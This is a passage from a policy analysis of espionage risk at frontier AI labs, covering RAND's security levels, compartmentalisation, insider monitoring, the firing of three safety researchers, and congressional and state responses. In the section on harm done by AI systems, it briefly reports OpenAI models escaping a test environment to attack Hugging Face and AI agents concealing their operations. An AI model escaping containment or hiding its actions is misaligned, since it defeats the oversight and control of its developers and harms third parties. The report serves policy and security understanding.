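The specialists' advice was mostly about people. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, quotes Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, who thinks companies should teach executives to recognise manipulation and give colleagues a way to step in when the boss won't listen. His warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business and encouragement to keep secrets. Tuddenham (2026), in *Bodyguards aren't enough*, also called for counterintelligence training for chief executives, citing the bugged OpenAI conference room and Huang's resignation. Revell (2026), in *Silicon Valley is 'a center for espionage,' former FBI agent warns*, reports that another former FBI agent called Silicon Valley "a center for espionage".

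This advice is sensible, but it has little to do with what Reuters's sources complained about, because teaching executives to spot honey traps doesn't limit who can read the code store.

The closest thing to expert comment on the complaints came after Hacktron's break-in, six weeks before Reuters published the complaints. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, told Plumb that a monorepo can become a "monolithic target" when one account has broad access to it. Erik Avakian, the former Pennsylvania security chief, said monorepos weren't dangerous in themselves, but he thought a company may be taking an unnecessary risk by keeping code that needs very different levels of trust together. Both men were talking about a stolen account rather than curious employees, but the weakness is the same.

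### Who profits from the advice

Many of the people who warn about espionage, including the chief executive of Strider, also sell protection against it. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs Insite Risk Management, told Reuters that demand for people with counterintelligence experience exceeds supply. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's best-known report on the subject, heads the security company Irregular.

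None of this makes them wrong. People who know a lot about espionage usually earn their living from it, and their view has some support from a wider group. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of 2 December, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, which found that China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate rivals all threaten AI companies. But a vendor's interest is a reason to discount its claims about the size of the threat, and to prefer advice that a company could follow without buying anything. Avakian's main recommendation, finding out what each account can actually reach, is mostly advice of that kind.

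The labs also have commercial motives for hiring former intelligence staff. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) connects the hiring rush with contracts from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which look like a lifeline now that the AI giants' valuations are shaky. A former CIA officer can help a lab both catch spies and sell to the CIA, so the number of such hires is an imperfect measure of how seriously a lab takes its security.

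### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a lab and grades defences on a five-step scale from SL1 to SL5, according to a short account of the same name on Irregular's company website. Each level is a set of measures that should stop attackers of a given strength, which RAND describes by the people, time and money behind one operation.

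| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies on ordinary business | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
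| SL5 | The most capable states pursuing a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money than a criminal syndicate but much better access. RAND puts both at the same level because defending against each takes a comparable investment.

RAND's claims are weaker for the higher security levels. It says an SL3 system can "likely" stop the attackers it is meant to stop, but only that one could "plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system. RAND also estimates that each of the top states can carry out more than 100 SL4 attacks a year, so a company as prominent as OpenAI should expect to be a target of some.

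The 2024 report was about weights. In May 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gave a first version of detailed requirements for AI data centres at the highest level. In July *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to algorithmic secrets, an update that matters more for OpenAI. It kept the same five attackers and added six attack methods, including shoulder surfing and drawing secrets out of people in conversation, for a total of 44.

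Algorithmic secrets have a separate set of levels (ISL1 to ISL5) because some of the best defences for weights don't work for ideas. At SL2, for instance, a lab keeps its weights only on servers and never on laptops, which rules out a whole class of thefts. It can't confine a training method to servers if three researchers know it by heart. A lab can also be at different levels for each, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its algorithmic secrets.

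OpenAI's firmest answer to Reuters was that the monorepo doesn't contain the weights. That would be a good answer under RAND's 2024 framework, but the employees were complaining about a kind of secret that RAND didn't cover properly until 2026.

The new levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts, half of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025 while the rest took part remotely. RAND also asked attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the big labs founded, for comments. The levels are therefore informed opinion about what should work, and nobody has tested whether an ISL3 company stops criminal syndicates.

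RAND's estimates of the attackers' sizes may also be out of date. RAND measured them in human effort in 2024, before AI agents could do much hacking, and reprinted them unchanged in 2026. Hacktron's AI-assisted break-in was closer to RAND's SL2 attacker than to its SL4 attacker in the people and time it took, which suggests that the higher kinds of attack now take less human effort. One success doesn't prove that OpenAI's defences fell short of level 2, because level 2 should stop most such attempts, not all.

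### Where the reported lapses fall on the scale

RAND hasn't graded OpenAI. The table lists the weaknesses that Reuters's sources described and two allegations by prosecutors in the recording device case, alongside the closest measures on RAND's list for algorithmic secrets.

| Weakness | Closest measures | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access to the code could see details of unrelated projects | Need-to-know sharing and access by role; later, formal compartments | ISL2, then ISL3 |
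| Much research documentation was on GitHub and Slack | Need-to-know sharing; later, sensitivity labels and rules for handling documents | ISL2, then ISL3 |
| Internal testing tools did not always get security reviews | Checks on outside software components; later, an independent assessment of each compartment | ISL3, then ISL4 (partial match) |
| An engineer allegedly used an internal AI tool to research executives' travel | Software that flags unusual behaviour | ISL3 |
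| Someone hid a recorder in a conference room | A ban on outside devices in secure areas and screening at exits | ISL4 |

The measures that address the two complaints made by all five sources begin at ISL2, where compartmentalisation is informal and means little more than sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that ISL2 costs little to run and that most frontier labs might already meet it. If the employees described OpenAI accurately, it didn't meet ISL2 on compartmentalisation for at least part of the period, and cost would be hard to cite as the reason.

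However, the employees also said that foreign governments could get in, and ISL2 isn't meant to stop a serious intelligence service. OpenAI could fix everything the employees complained about, reach ISL3, and still be vulnerable to the attackers they were most worried about. Restricting access to the monorepo is still worthwhile, because many of the methods that RAND's experts thought worked for any attacker, such as using exposed passwords or deceiving staff, succeed through ordinary carelessness, and a state will use them too if they are available. But tighter permissions would mostly just make espionage slower and easier to notice.

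### What each defence would fix

RAND's experts agreed most strongly on **compartmentalisation**, the only measure that directly addresses the complaints about code and documents. It limits the damage from every kind of thief, whether a hacker with a stolen account or an employee with a grudge. At ISL3, a company documents its compartments, lists who belongs to each and enforces the list in software. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so even an agent planted in the company by a foreign state would get only one area of research.

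**Reviewing internal tools** matters more than it did when the first employees complained, because an AI assistant can unintentionally undo compartmentalisation. An assistant that has read the whole codebase may answer a question from someone who isn't allowed to open the relevant files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier labs are increasingly worried about this. The obvious rule is that an assistant should never read more than the person asking is allowed to read, but it's easy to break this rule by connecting the assistant with an administrator's account.

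Avakian advised security teams to start with the credential an agent uses rather than with the agent. They should list every agent and every service it connects to, then check, rather than assume, what each agent can reach. If nobody can answer quickly, he said, "that's probably the first problem to fix".

**Insider-risk monitoring** is meant to catch people who misuse access they are supposed to have. The software looks for unusual patterns, such as an engineer opening hundreds of files outside her project. It works much better after compartmentalisation, because such behaviour doesn't stand out in a company where everyone reads everything.

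**Vetting** is meant to catch applicants who aren't who they claim to be. It fixes none of the weaknesses that Reuters's sources described, and it can't catch someone a government recruits after he joins. RAND includes screening of new hires starting at ISL3 and something like a government security clearance at ISL5.

**Separated offices** protect conversations, whiteboards and screens. They wouldn't protect Slack messages, but some algorithmic secrets are short enough to overhear. RAND's experts disagreed about more elaborate measures, such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Those from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the expense, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against states. Both groups were presumably generalising from the attacks they had seen, and the intelligence experts had seen more attacks by states.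 But they may also have given the expense too little weight, because they had spent their careers in places where someone else paid for the shielding.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

On 24 November the Financial Times published an investigation by Patrick McGee and Rafe Rosner-Uddin into how big technology companies are responding to state espionage. Constantin summarises it. The newspaper relied partly on a person familiar with each company's plans, so much of its sourcing is as anonymous as that of the Reuters report. The hiring figures in the table come from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, via Reuters and Ma.

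| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff from intelligence or law enforcement | Has hired from the CIA; an FBI veteran runs corporate security | Has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles | Not reported |
| Counterintelligence hires in 2026 (and 2025) | 22 (9) | 33 (14) | Not reported |
| Well-known advisers | A former NSA director on the board | A council that includes a former senator and a former CIA deputy director | Not reported |
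| Separated offices | "Tented spaces", turnstiles, separate areas for public and private meeting rooms | Not reported | The Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter |
| Vetting and monitoring | Invests against insider attacks, by its own account | Strict vetting, access controls and monitoring, by its own account | Not reported |

The FBI veteran is Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the bureau. He joined OpenAI in August 2025, more than a year before a recorder was found in its conference room.

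Meta's arrangement seems the strictest on paper, since even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Meta also has the simplest task, because it is protecting one lab inside a much larger company whose other staff mostly don't need to know about the lab's work. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a much larger share of the company works on the models.

The table is not a reliable ranking of the three companies, although Anthropic appears ahead on people and OpenAI on buildings. Measures marked "not reported" may still exist, and the table counts every hire equally, whether the person runs a programme or reads security alerts at night. The table also doesn't show who at each company can read the code or research notes, which was the subject of the complaints about OpenAI.

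Anthropic gave the most concrete warning, in the securities filing it made before its stock-market listing in November. It told investors that it had been, and expected to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities", and that state-backed actors and competitors might put pressure on staff after they join. Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings, partly so that shareholders can't complain later, but Anthropic believes it has already had such applicants. They may not have wanted its secrets. US prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who got remote technology jobs under stolen identities, largely to earn money for their government.

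### What the higher levels would cost

The salaries are affordable. Most counterintelligence jobs at AI companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, so OpenAI's 22 hires in 2026 probably cost it between $4.4 million and $11 million annually. Meta reportedly offered individual AI researchers more than that total in 2025.

The disruption to people's work is a much larger burden, and RAND doesn't put numbers on it. Its experts expect staff to start noticing the restrictions at ISL3, where a lab bans personal devices and USB drives from AI research and controls copying and screenshots. At ISL4, researchers can work remotely only from approved places, and they must report certain relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. Nobody can use an AI coding assistant that runs outside the company's own systems, which would affect OpenAI less than most companies because it makes its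 own assistant. ISL5 could include living quarters on site. It also stops anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this especially hard for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

Some of these measures take years to prepare, and some may need the government's help. RAND therefore suggests that a lab which might later want ISL4 or ISL5 should start planning now, even if it ends up adopting neither.

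Whether strict security is worthwhile depends on the secret. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months, a factor of nearly three a year. A thief who learned everything a lab had discovered in the past year could therefore, very roughly, train an equally good model with a third of the computing power otherwise needed. A year's discoveries are worth guarding closely, but a trick that competitors will find for themselves within a few weeks probably isn't, and classifying it slows the lab's own researchers for nothing.

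RAND's experts broadly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the expense. Only the labs are in a good position to judge that, and they don't bear all of the loss if they judge wrongly.

### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Two days after the Justice Department announced the charge against OpenAI's Saudi engineer, the conservative site Hot Air published Sexton (2026), *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* The headline is an example of how one accusation can turn into suspicion of a whole group. In its summary for search engines, the site said that OpenAI had uncovered a spy, although prosecutors hadn't charged anyone with spying.

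In an invented example, a lab has 5,000 employees, two of whom are spies. Its monitoring software flags a spy 90% of the time and an innocent person 1% of the time, so it flags about 50 innocent people and an average of 1.8 spies, or about 28 innocent people per spy. If 2,000 of the employees are foreign-born, both spies are among them, and the lab somehow knows this and monitors only those 2,000, the software still flags about 11 innocent people per spy. In reality, a lab wouldn't know the spies were foreign-born, and a foreign service that noticed the policy would recruit someone born in America.

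Such a policy would also drive people away from the labs, which depend on immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 slightly more of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China than in the United States. That same year, the Justice Department closed its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, after critics argued that it had made scientists of Chinese origin afraid to work in America. Several of its cases against academics had collapsed.

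Specialists can reply that good insider-risk programmes screen for behaviour, not nationality. This is mostly right, and compartmentalisation is fairer still, because it restricts everyone's access without accusing anyone. The reply is weaker at ISL5, the top of RAND's scale. US security clearances are almost entirely limited to citizens, so a lab that required them at that level would exclude many of its own researchers from its most important work. RAND allows for an equivalent check, but no company has shown what that would look like.

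Rules about reporting foreign relationships are harder to make fair for employees with family abroad. The rules apply to everyone, but an engineer with parents in Riyadh or Shanghai will spend much more time filling in the forms than a colleague from Ohio. A lab can reduce the unfairness by saying in advance which contacts matter and by not holding a report against the person who files it, though it probably can't remove the unfairness entirely.

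### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Secrecy rules can also hinder people trying to make AI safer. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to Chan's (2026) Associated Press story, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and said it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust". It didn't say what the three had shared or with whom.

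The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also warned that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was discouraging staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

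These accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have sent METR something that a rule forbade. OpenAI could have found a real breach and punished him more severely than it would have punished someone less troublesome. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the messages and the policy, and neither side has published them. If the messages are sensitive, OpenAI has a decent reason to withhold them, but that reason would also be convenient for a company that was in the wrong.

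The company's position deserves some sympathy. A lab can't exempt safety researchers from its security rules, because spies would then seek those jobs. Evaluators also hold valuable information and presumably have weaker defences than the labs. And OpenAI was under unusual strain, since federal agents arrested its Saudi engineer on the day it explained the dismissals. No evidence connects the two cases, but managers who had just found a recorder in a conference room may have been less forgiving about information leaving the company.

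On the other hand, this was at least the second time OpenAI had dismissed someone who worked on safety after a dispute over sharing material with outsiders. Leopold Aschenbrenner's case in 2024 was similar. Staff will notice the pattern, whatever the merits of each case. A researcher who isn't sure what she may tell an evaluator will say less, and the evaluator won't know what is missing.

The people who spoke to Reuters wanted OpenAI to guard its information more closely, but doing so would also make it easier for the company to identify employees who talk to journalists. RAND's lists include methods that work as well on whistleblowers as on spies, such as watermarks on documents for ISL3 and, for ISL4, "canary traps", in which a company gives different people slightly different false information to see which version leaks.

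### Protected channels

A lab can build exceptions for whistleblowers into its security from the start. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection at ISL2, alongside staff training and need-to-know sharing, so RAND treats them as part of basic security. An employee who can safely report a security weakness, and expects somebody to fix it, has much less reason to go to a journalist. In *The Chinese Honey Trap at NVIDIA*, Buma (2026), a former FBI agent, similarly argues that whistleblowers and preventive counterintelligence are both essential because adversaries move faster than institutions do.

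The three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company, and the same arrangement could work for evaluators. An evaluator who reads documents on OpenAI's machines, under a confidentiality agreement, takes away far less material than one who receives files by e-mail. ISL3 already requires a list of authorised people for each compartment, and a lab could include METR's staff. The lab could also list what its researchers may tell an evaluator, and name someone who can clear anything doubtful in advance. An employee who followed that advice couldn't lose her job for it. If Korbak and OpenAI had agreed on such a list, they would have had much less to argue about.

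The arrangement's weakness is that the company still controls it. A lab that decides what evaluators see can withhold embarrassing information, and a confidentiality agreement can stop them from saying so. The person who settles disputes should therefore not report to the managers whose work is being evaluated. Reporting to a board committee would be better, though Aschenbrenner says he received a formal reprimand for his warning to OpenAI's board. Such a channel protects people only if they believe it will, and after October OpenAI's staff have some reason to wait and see how the company treats the next person who uses it.

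## How lawmakers and governments responded

Searches turned up no response to the Reuters report of 3 November from any legislator, agency or government. The searches didn't cover the websites of congressional committees, the White House or the FBI, so they could have missed a statement there. The report came out on the day of the US midterm elections, but there is no evidence that the elections explain the apparent lack of response, and politicians had the rest of November to comment.

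By early December, Congress was looking into a different espionage story. Two House committees interviewed Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia for 12 hours about security concerns arising from his relations with an alleged Chinese spy, according to White in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

Officials responded much faster to the arrest at OpenAI in October. In *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, Goswami (2026) took the FBI's quick work and public announcement as a sign of how high the stakes are for the government and the labs. Another, more mundane explanation for the speed is that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the accused engineer, was about to fly to Saudi Arabia. The best-documented Saudi response is the consulate's offer to cover his bond.

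American officials had been working on AI security for months before the Reuters report, but mostly on different problems from the one its sources described.

| Date in 2026 | Official step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Two senators write to nine AI companies | Spying |
| 25 June | House China committee holds a hearing | Spying |
| 21 July | House Intelligence Committee holds a hearing | Spying, among many other threats |
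| 9–10 September | Senators question OpenAI | Harm done by AI systems |
| 30 September | Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | Harm done by AI systems |
| 13 October | Two senators write to the White House | Harm done by AI systems |
| Late October | Twenty House Democrats write to OpenAI | Treatment of whistleblowers |
| 20 November | Two House committees publish an investigation | Chinese models and copying of American ones |
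| 2 December | House subcommittee holds a hearing | Cyberattacks that use AI |

### Spying on AI companies

The official inquiry most closely related to the employees' complaints came six months before Reuters published them. Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine AI companies how they detect and guard against Chinese espionage, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). OpenAI was presumably one of the nine. Its answer would show how the company described its defences before the summer's repairs, and that description could be compared with the complaints.

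In June the House Select Committee on China took up the same threat. IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (2026) describes lawmakers' warnings about a campaign that combines economic espionage, cyber operations and commercial investment. But *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses also cautioned against broad anti-China measures. The same worry arises when a lab starts to suspect its foreign-born staff.

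The House Intelligence Committee's 21 July hearing, "25 Years After 9/11: Confronting the Next Generation of Threats," is the fullest public discussion of whether US agencies are ready to protect the labs, although the labs were only one of its topics. The committee describes the hearing as part of a yearlong bipartisan review (House Intelligence Committee, 2026).

Four former officials gave Congress fairly pessimistic testimony. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). He said that after 2001, counterterrorism drew resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, thought a Chinese intelligence officer today would be looking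 at the companies that build frontier models. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the technology was advancing faster than government institutions, according to IANS (2026). Seth Jones, a former Special Operations Command official, said many individual states are badly equipped to track Chinese spying.

Their proposals were less detailed than their description of the problem. They wanted the agencies to devote more resources to protecting AI companies, and Cilluffo wanted to rethink counterintelligence for a world in which companies hold many of the secrets. Buchanan asked for tougher enforcement of the controls on exporting advanced chips to China. This would make some thefts less useful, because a country short of chips can do less with a stolen model or training method, but it wouldn't prevent them. Defense One reports no proposal about who inside a lab should have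 access to what information.

The written testimony is even broader. In *25 Years After 9/11*, Jones deals mostly with missiles, drones, sabotage and influence campaigns, but he says that Chinese hackers target companies partly to skip the slow research stage, which is why anyone would want a lab's algorithmic secrets. A month after the hearing, the House Intelligence Committee published its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), which makes 20 recommendations.

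The government has already gone further to protect quantum computing research than advanced AI. Recent executive orders directed the FBI and the intelligence agencies to better protect quantum research from foreign spies. The White House has also directed national security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI, but, according to Defense One, it has not set up an equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI.

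David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, gave the same committee a much more specific plan at a later hearing. His *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* names three threats to frontier labs: hacking, insiders, and industrial-scale distillation. Feith proposes a "security compact" in which the government would supply classified threat intelligence, help with vetting and investigations, and respond quickly to incidents. In return, the labs would meet serious standards for privileged access, monitoring, suppliers, and incident response.

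Feith also wants the government to notice when a company becomes worth spying on, which he calls crossing a "counterintelligence threshold". The founder would then get a named contact, threat briefings and a voluntary security assessment. Stricter duties would follow only if the company received classified information or sensitive contracts. A threshold like this might have helped OpenAI before ChatGPT, when some staff already thought its secrets were exposed but few officials had much reason to think about the company. Feith discusses the Google engineer Linwei Ding at some length but never mentions the recorder at OpenAI, so he probably testified before October.

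Congress has passed a little legislation on AI security. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to draw up security requirements for the AI it buys, covering theft and insider threats. These can bind a lab as a contractor, though mainly for the systems it sells to the military. A House bill of June 2025, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have the National Security Agency write a "playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft. The House Intelligence Committee (2025) advanced the SECURE Act inside its annual intelligence bill, to make US counterintelligence more proactive and unified. That would change how agencies work, which could help the labs indirectly.

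The investigation published on 20 November concerns American AI secrets and came out 17 days after the Reuters report, but it was probably not a reaction to it. An investigation of this size almost certainly began long before November, and its main complaint about copying involves what anyone can learn by questioning a model from outside. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is mainly about American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models, which it compares to the cheap Huawei equipment that Washington later paid to remove. One of its five findings is that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announces the same work under a headline about getting US companies "addicted" to Chinese AI.

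### Harm done by AI systems

Congress gave more attention to the OpenAI models that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July. Representative Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in August and September. Casar (2026) said the company's first reply revealed "significant security errors", such as improper sandboxing. Someone who read only that phrase in November could easily have mistaken it for an earlier warning about spies.

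Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded answers after press reports that AI agents had concealed their operations (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). A day later, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models' risks. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

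Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. Altman declined to appear, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The senators mostly discussed whether developers should pay for damage their systems cause, and whether American safeguards would let China get ahead. According to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu, a bill by Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model does something risky that its developer didn't intend.

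On 13 October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the White House for federal standards, independent testing and audits. The Justice Department announced the charge against Alfozan the same day, but *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) attributes the letter to models escaping their test environments. The December hearing was about cyberattacks in general. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* announces another hearing for 10 December, on frontier AI, encryption and readiness for a major incident.

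None of this was a reaction to the espionage reports. All of it except the December hearings came before 3 November, and the lawmakers were asking about containment. But coverage often mixes containment with espionage. White's article on the December hearing, for instance, moves from AI-driven attacks to Huang and the alleged spy within a paragraph.

In one part of their letter, Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked for standards for the environments in which companies develop, train and test AI systems. They were concerned about AI agents escaping those environments, but such standards could also restrict who has access to them.

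The letter from House Democrats is the closest of these documents to the Reuters report in date and subject. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty members had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on a model in place until independent oversight exists. They were responding to the dismissal of three safety researchers. Three days later, Reuters published complaints from people who apparently preferred to remain anonymous.

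### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. OpenAI is well above both thresholds. These developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

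The law therefore covers model weights and insiders who might steal them. It has no similar requirement for internal code, research notes or training methods, which Reuters's sources were worried about. OpenAI could comply with the provision on weights while letting every employee read every research document.

Even for model weights, the law sets no minimum level of protection. A company must describe its practices and follow them, so a company with weak practices would comply on this point if it published them and kept to them. Publication puts some pressure on companies because customers and journalists can compare frameworks, but companies may leave out details to protect their trade secrets or security.

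The law requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but a theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company would probably not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had secretly copied a model and was running it in its own country. The 2023 theft of technical discussions from OpenAI's messaging system probably would not have required a report either, even if the law had existed then.

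Fines reach $1 million per violation. The August security sprint took about ten person-years of work. If an engineer costs OpenAI $500,000 a year, the sprint cost about $5 million, five times the maximum fine for one violation. OpenAI wants to list its shares, so the risk of a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general probably matters more to it than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including on model weights, so it has much the same gap for algorithmic secrets. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is similar, but it also requires annual independent audits from 2028. "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

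Audits could matter more than the wording of any framework, because an auditor can ask to see who has access to a folder instead of taking the company's word for it, as readers of a published document must. But auditors check a company against its obligations, so they will have little reason to look at research notes if neither the law nor the company's framework covers them.

### Who can warn about weak security

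SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with the problem. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

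An OpenAI security engineer who reported that the company wasn't following its published practices for model weights would very likely qualify for the law's protection. A product engineer who told her manager that too many colleagues could read the monorepo probably wouldn't, because of both her job and the subject of her warning. The law wouldn't protect either of them for talking to a reporter.

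Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. This would eventually produce dated records of what leaders knew, which are missing for the warnings before ChatGPT. But the channel covers only the kinds of danger specified in the law, so a complaint about Slack permissions might never enter it.

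The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. New York and Illinois have general laws that protect employees who report lawbreaking or a serious danger to public health or safety, and California has one for reports of lawbreaking. These general laws cover more kinds of employees but are less useful for reporting security lapses like these, since letting too many people read research notes isn't usually illegal.

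The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fit the Reuters complaints much better. It would protect people who report a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal advanced AI technology. An employee wouldn't have to show that the lapse could kill anybody. Such reports may themselves contain secrets, so the offices receiving them would also need adequate security.

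### Voluntary standards

Federal policy has mostly relied on cooperation. According to Johnson, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has worked with companies voluntarily and focused on measuring what models can do. The administration says it has agreed a framework for safety testing with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but it had not published the framework by mid-October. White describes the major developers' safety commitments as nonbinding.

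Voluntary standards have advantages. A lab can change its controls in a week, while a regulation can take years. RAND's security levels are also still too untested to write into law with much confidence. Companies may speak more frankly to officials who can't fine them. OpenAI introduced its restricted "tents" and ran its security sprint though no law required either.

The main weakness of a voluntary standard is that a lab can ignore it and gain the time its rivals spend following it. Outsiders also can't check whether labs are following an agreement if they can't read it. The companies have another reason to prefer voluntary agreements, which let them decide which of their failures the government hears about. An agreement to cooperate might not have led OpenAI to tell the FBI about the 2023 breach if executives still thought the hacker was harmless.

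### Mandatory standards

The best argument for binding rules is that they would slow every American lab together, so none would fall behind the others by protecting itself. They could also make companies consider the harm a theft does to the country.

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has proposed federal cybersecurity standards. In April, he told a congressional commission that AI is an area of intense competition with China (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). According to CSET's summary of his proposals, he also thinks the government should "demand assurances" that AI companies can protect the technology before it finances them, finds them energy and water, or relieves them of regulation. This seems fair, and it gives companies more to lose than a small fine.

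At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison asked where existing laws fall short, so that Congress would know before writing new ones. He pointed out that fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers are already illegal. Those laws punish the thief, who may be abroad, but do little to make a company secure its research.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told the same hearing that the agency can already investigate AI developers' data security under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Section 5 works well for customers' data but poorly for algorithmic secrets, because an "unfair" practice has to injure consumers, and ChatGPT users lose very little when a foreign lab learns how OpenAI trains its models. The agency could still act if a company deceived the public about its security.

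Other objections are stronger than Burlison's. Attackers change their methods faster than agencies change rules, and companies can end up paying for paperwork that satisfies auditors but doesn't stop attackers. Strict rules would also be hard on smaller labs, though revenue thresholds like those in the state laws are one way to avoid that.

Senators usually bring up China as a reason not to regulate. Joni Ernst told the September hearing that China wouldn't pause if the United States did. The argument is much weaker against rules to prevent theft than against a pause, because theft is one of the ways China could catch up. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute argues that China's shortages of capital, talent and chips push it to catch up by illegitimate means. If Mahmood (2026) is right, rules that delay American labs by a month could delay their Chinese competitors by longer.

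A duty to report thefts would be the least burdensome rule to start with. Morgan Plummer, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, included incident reporting among the mandatory safeguards he suggested in December. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology warned that gaps in current requirements could keep regulators from noticing threats across the private sector. Reporting the theft at OpenAI to the FBI in 2023 would have let someone with more information than the company's executives judge who the hacker was.

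### Government help with vetting and threat intelligence

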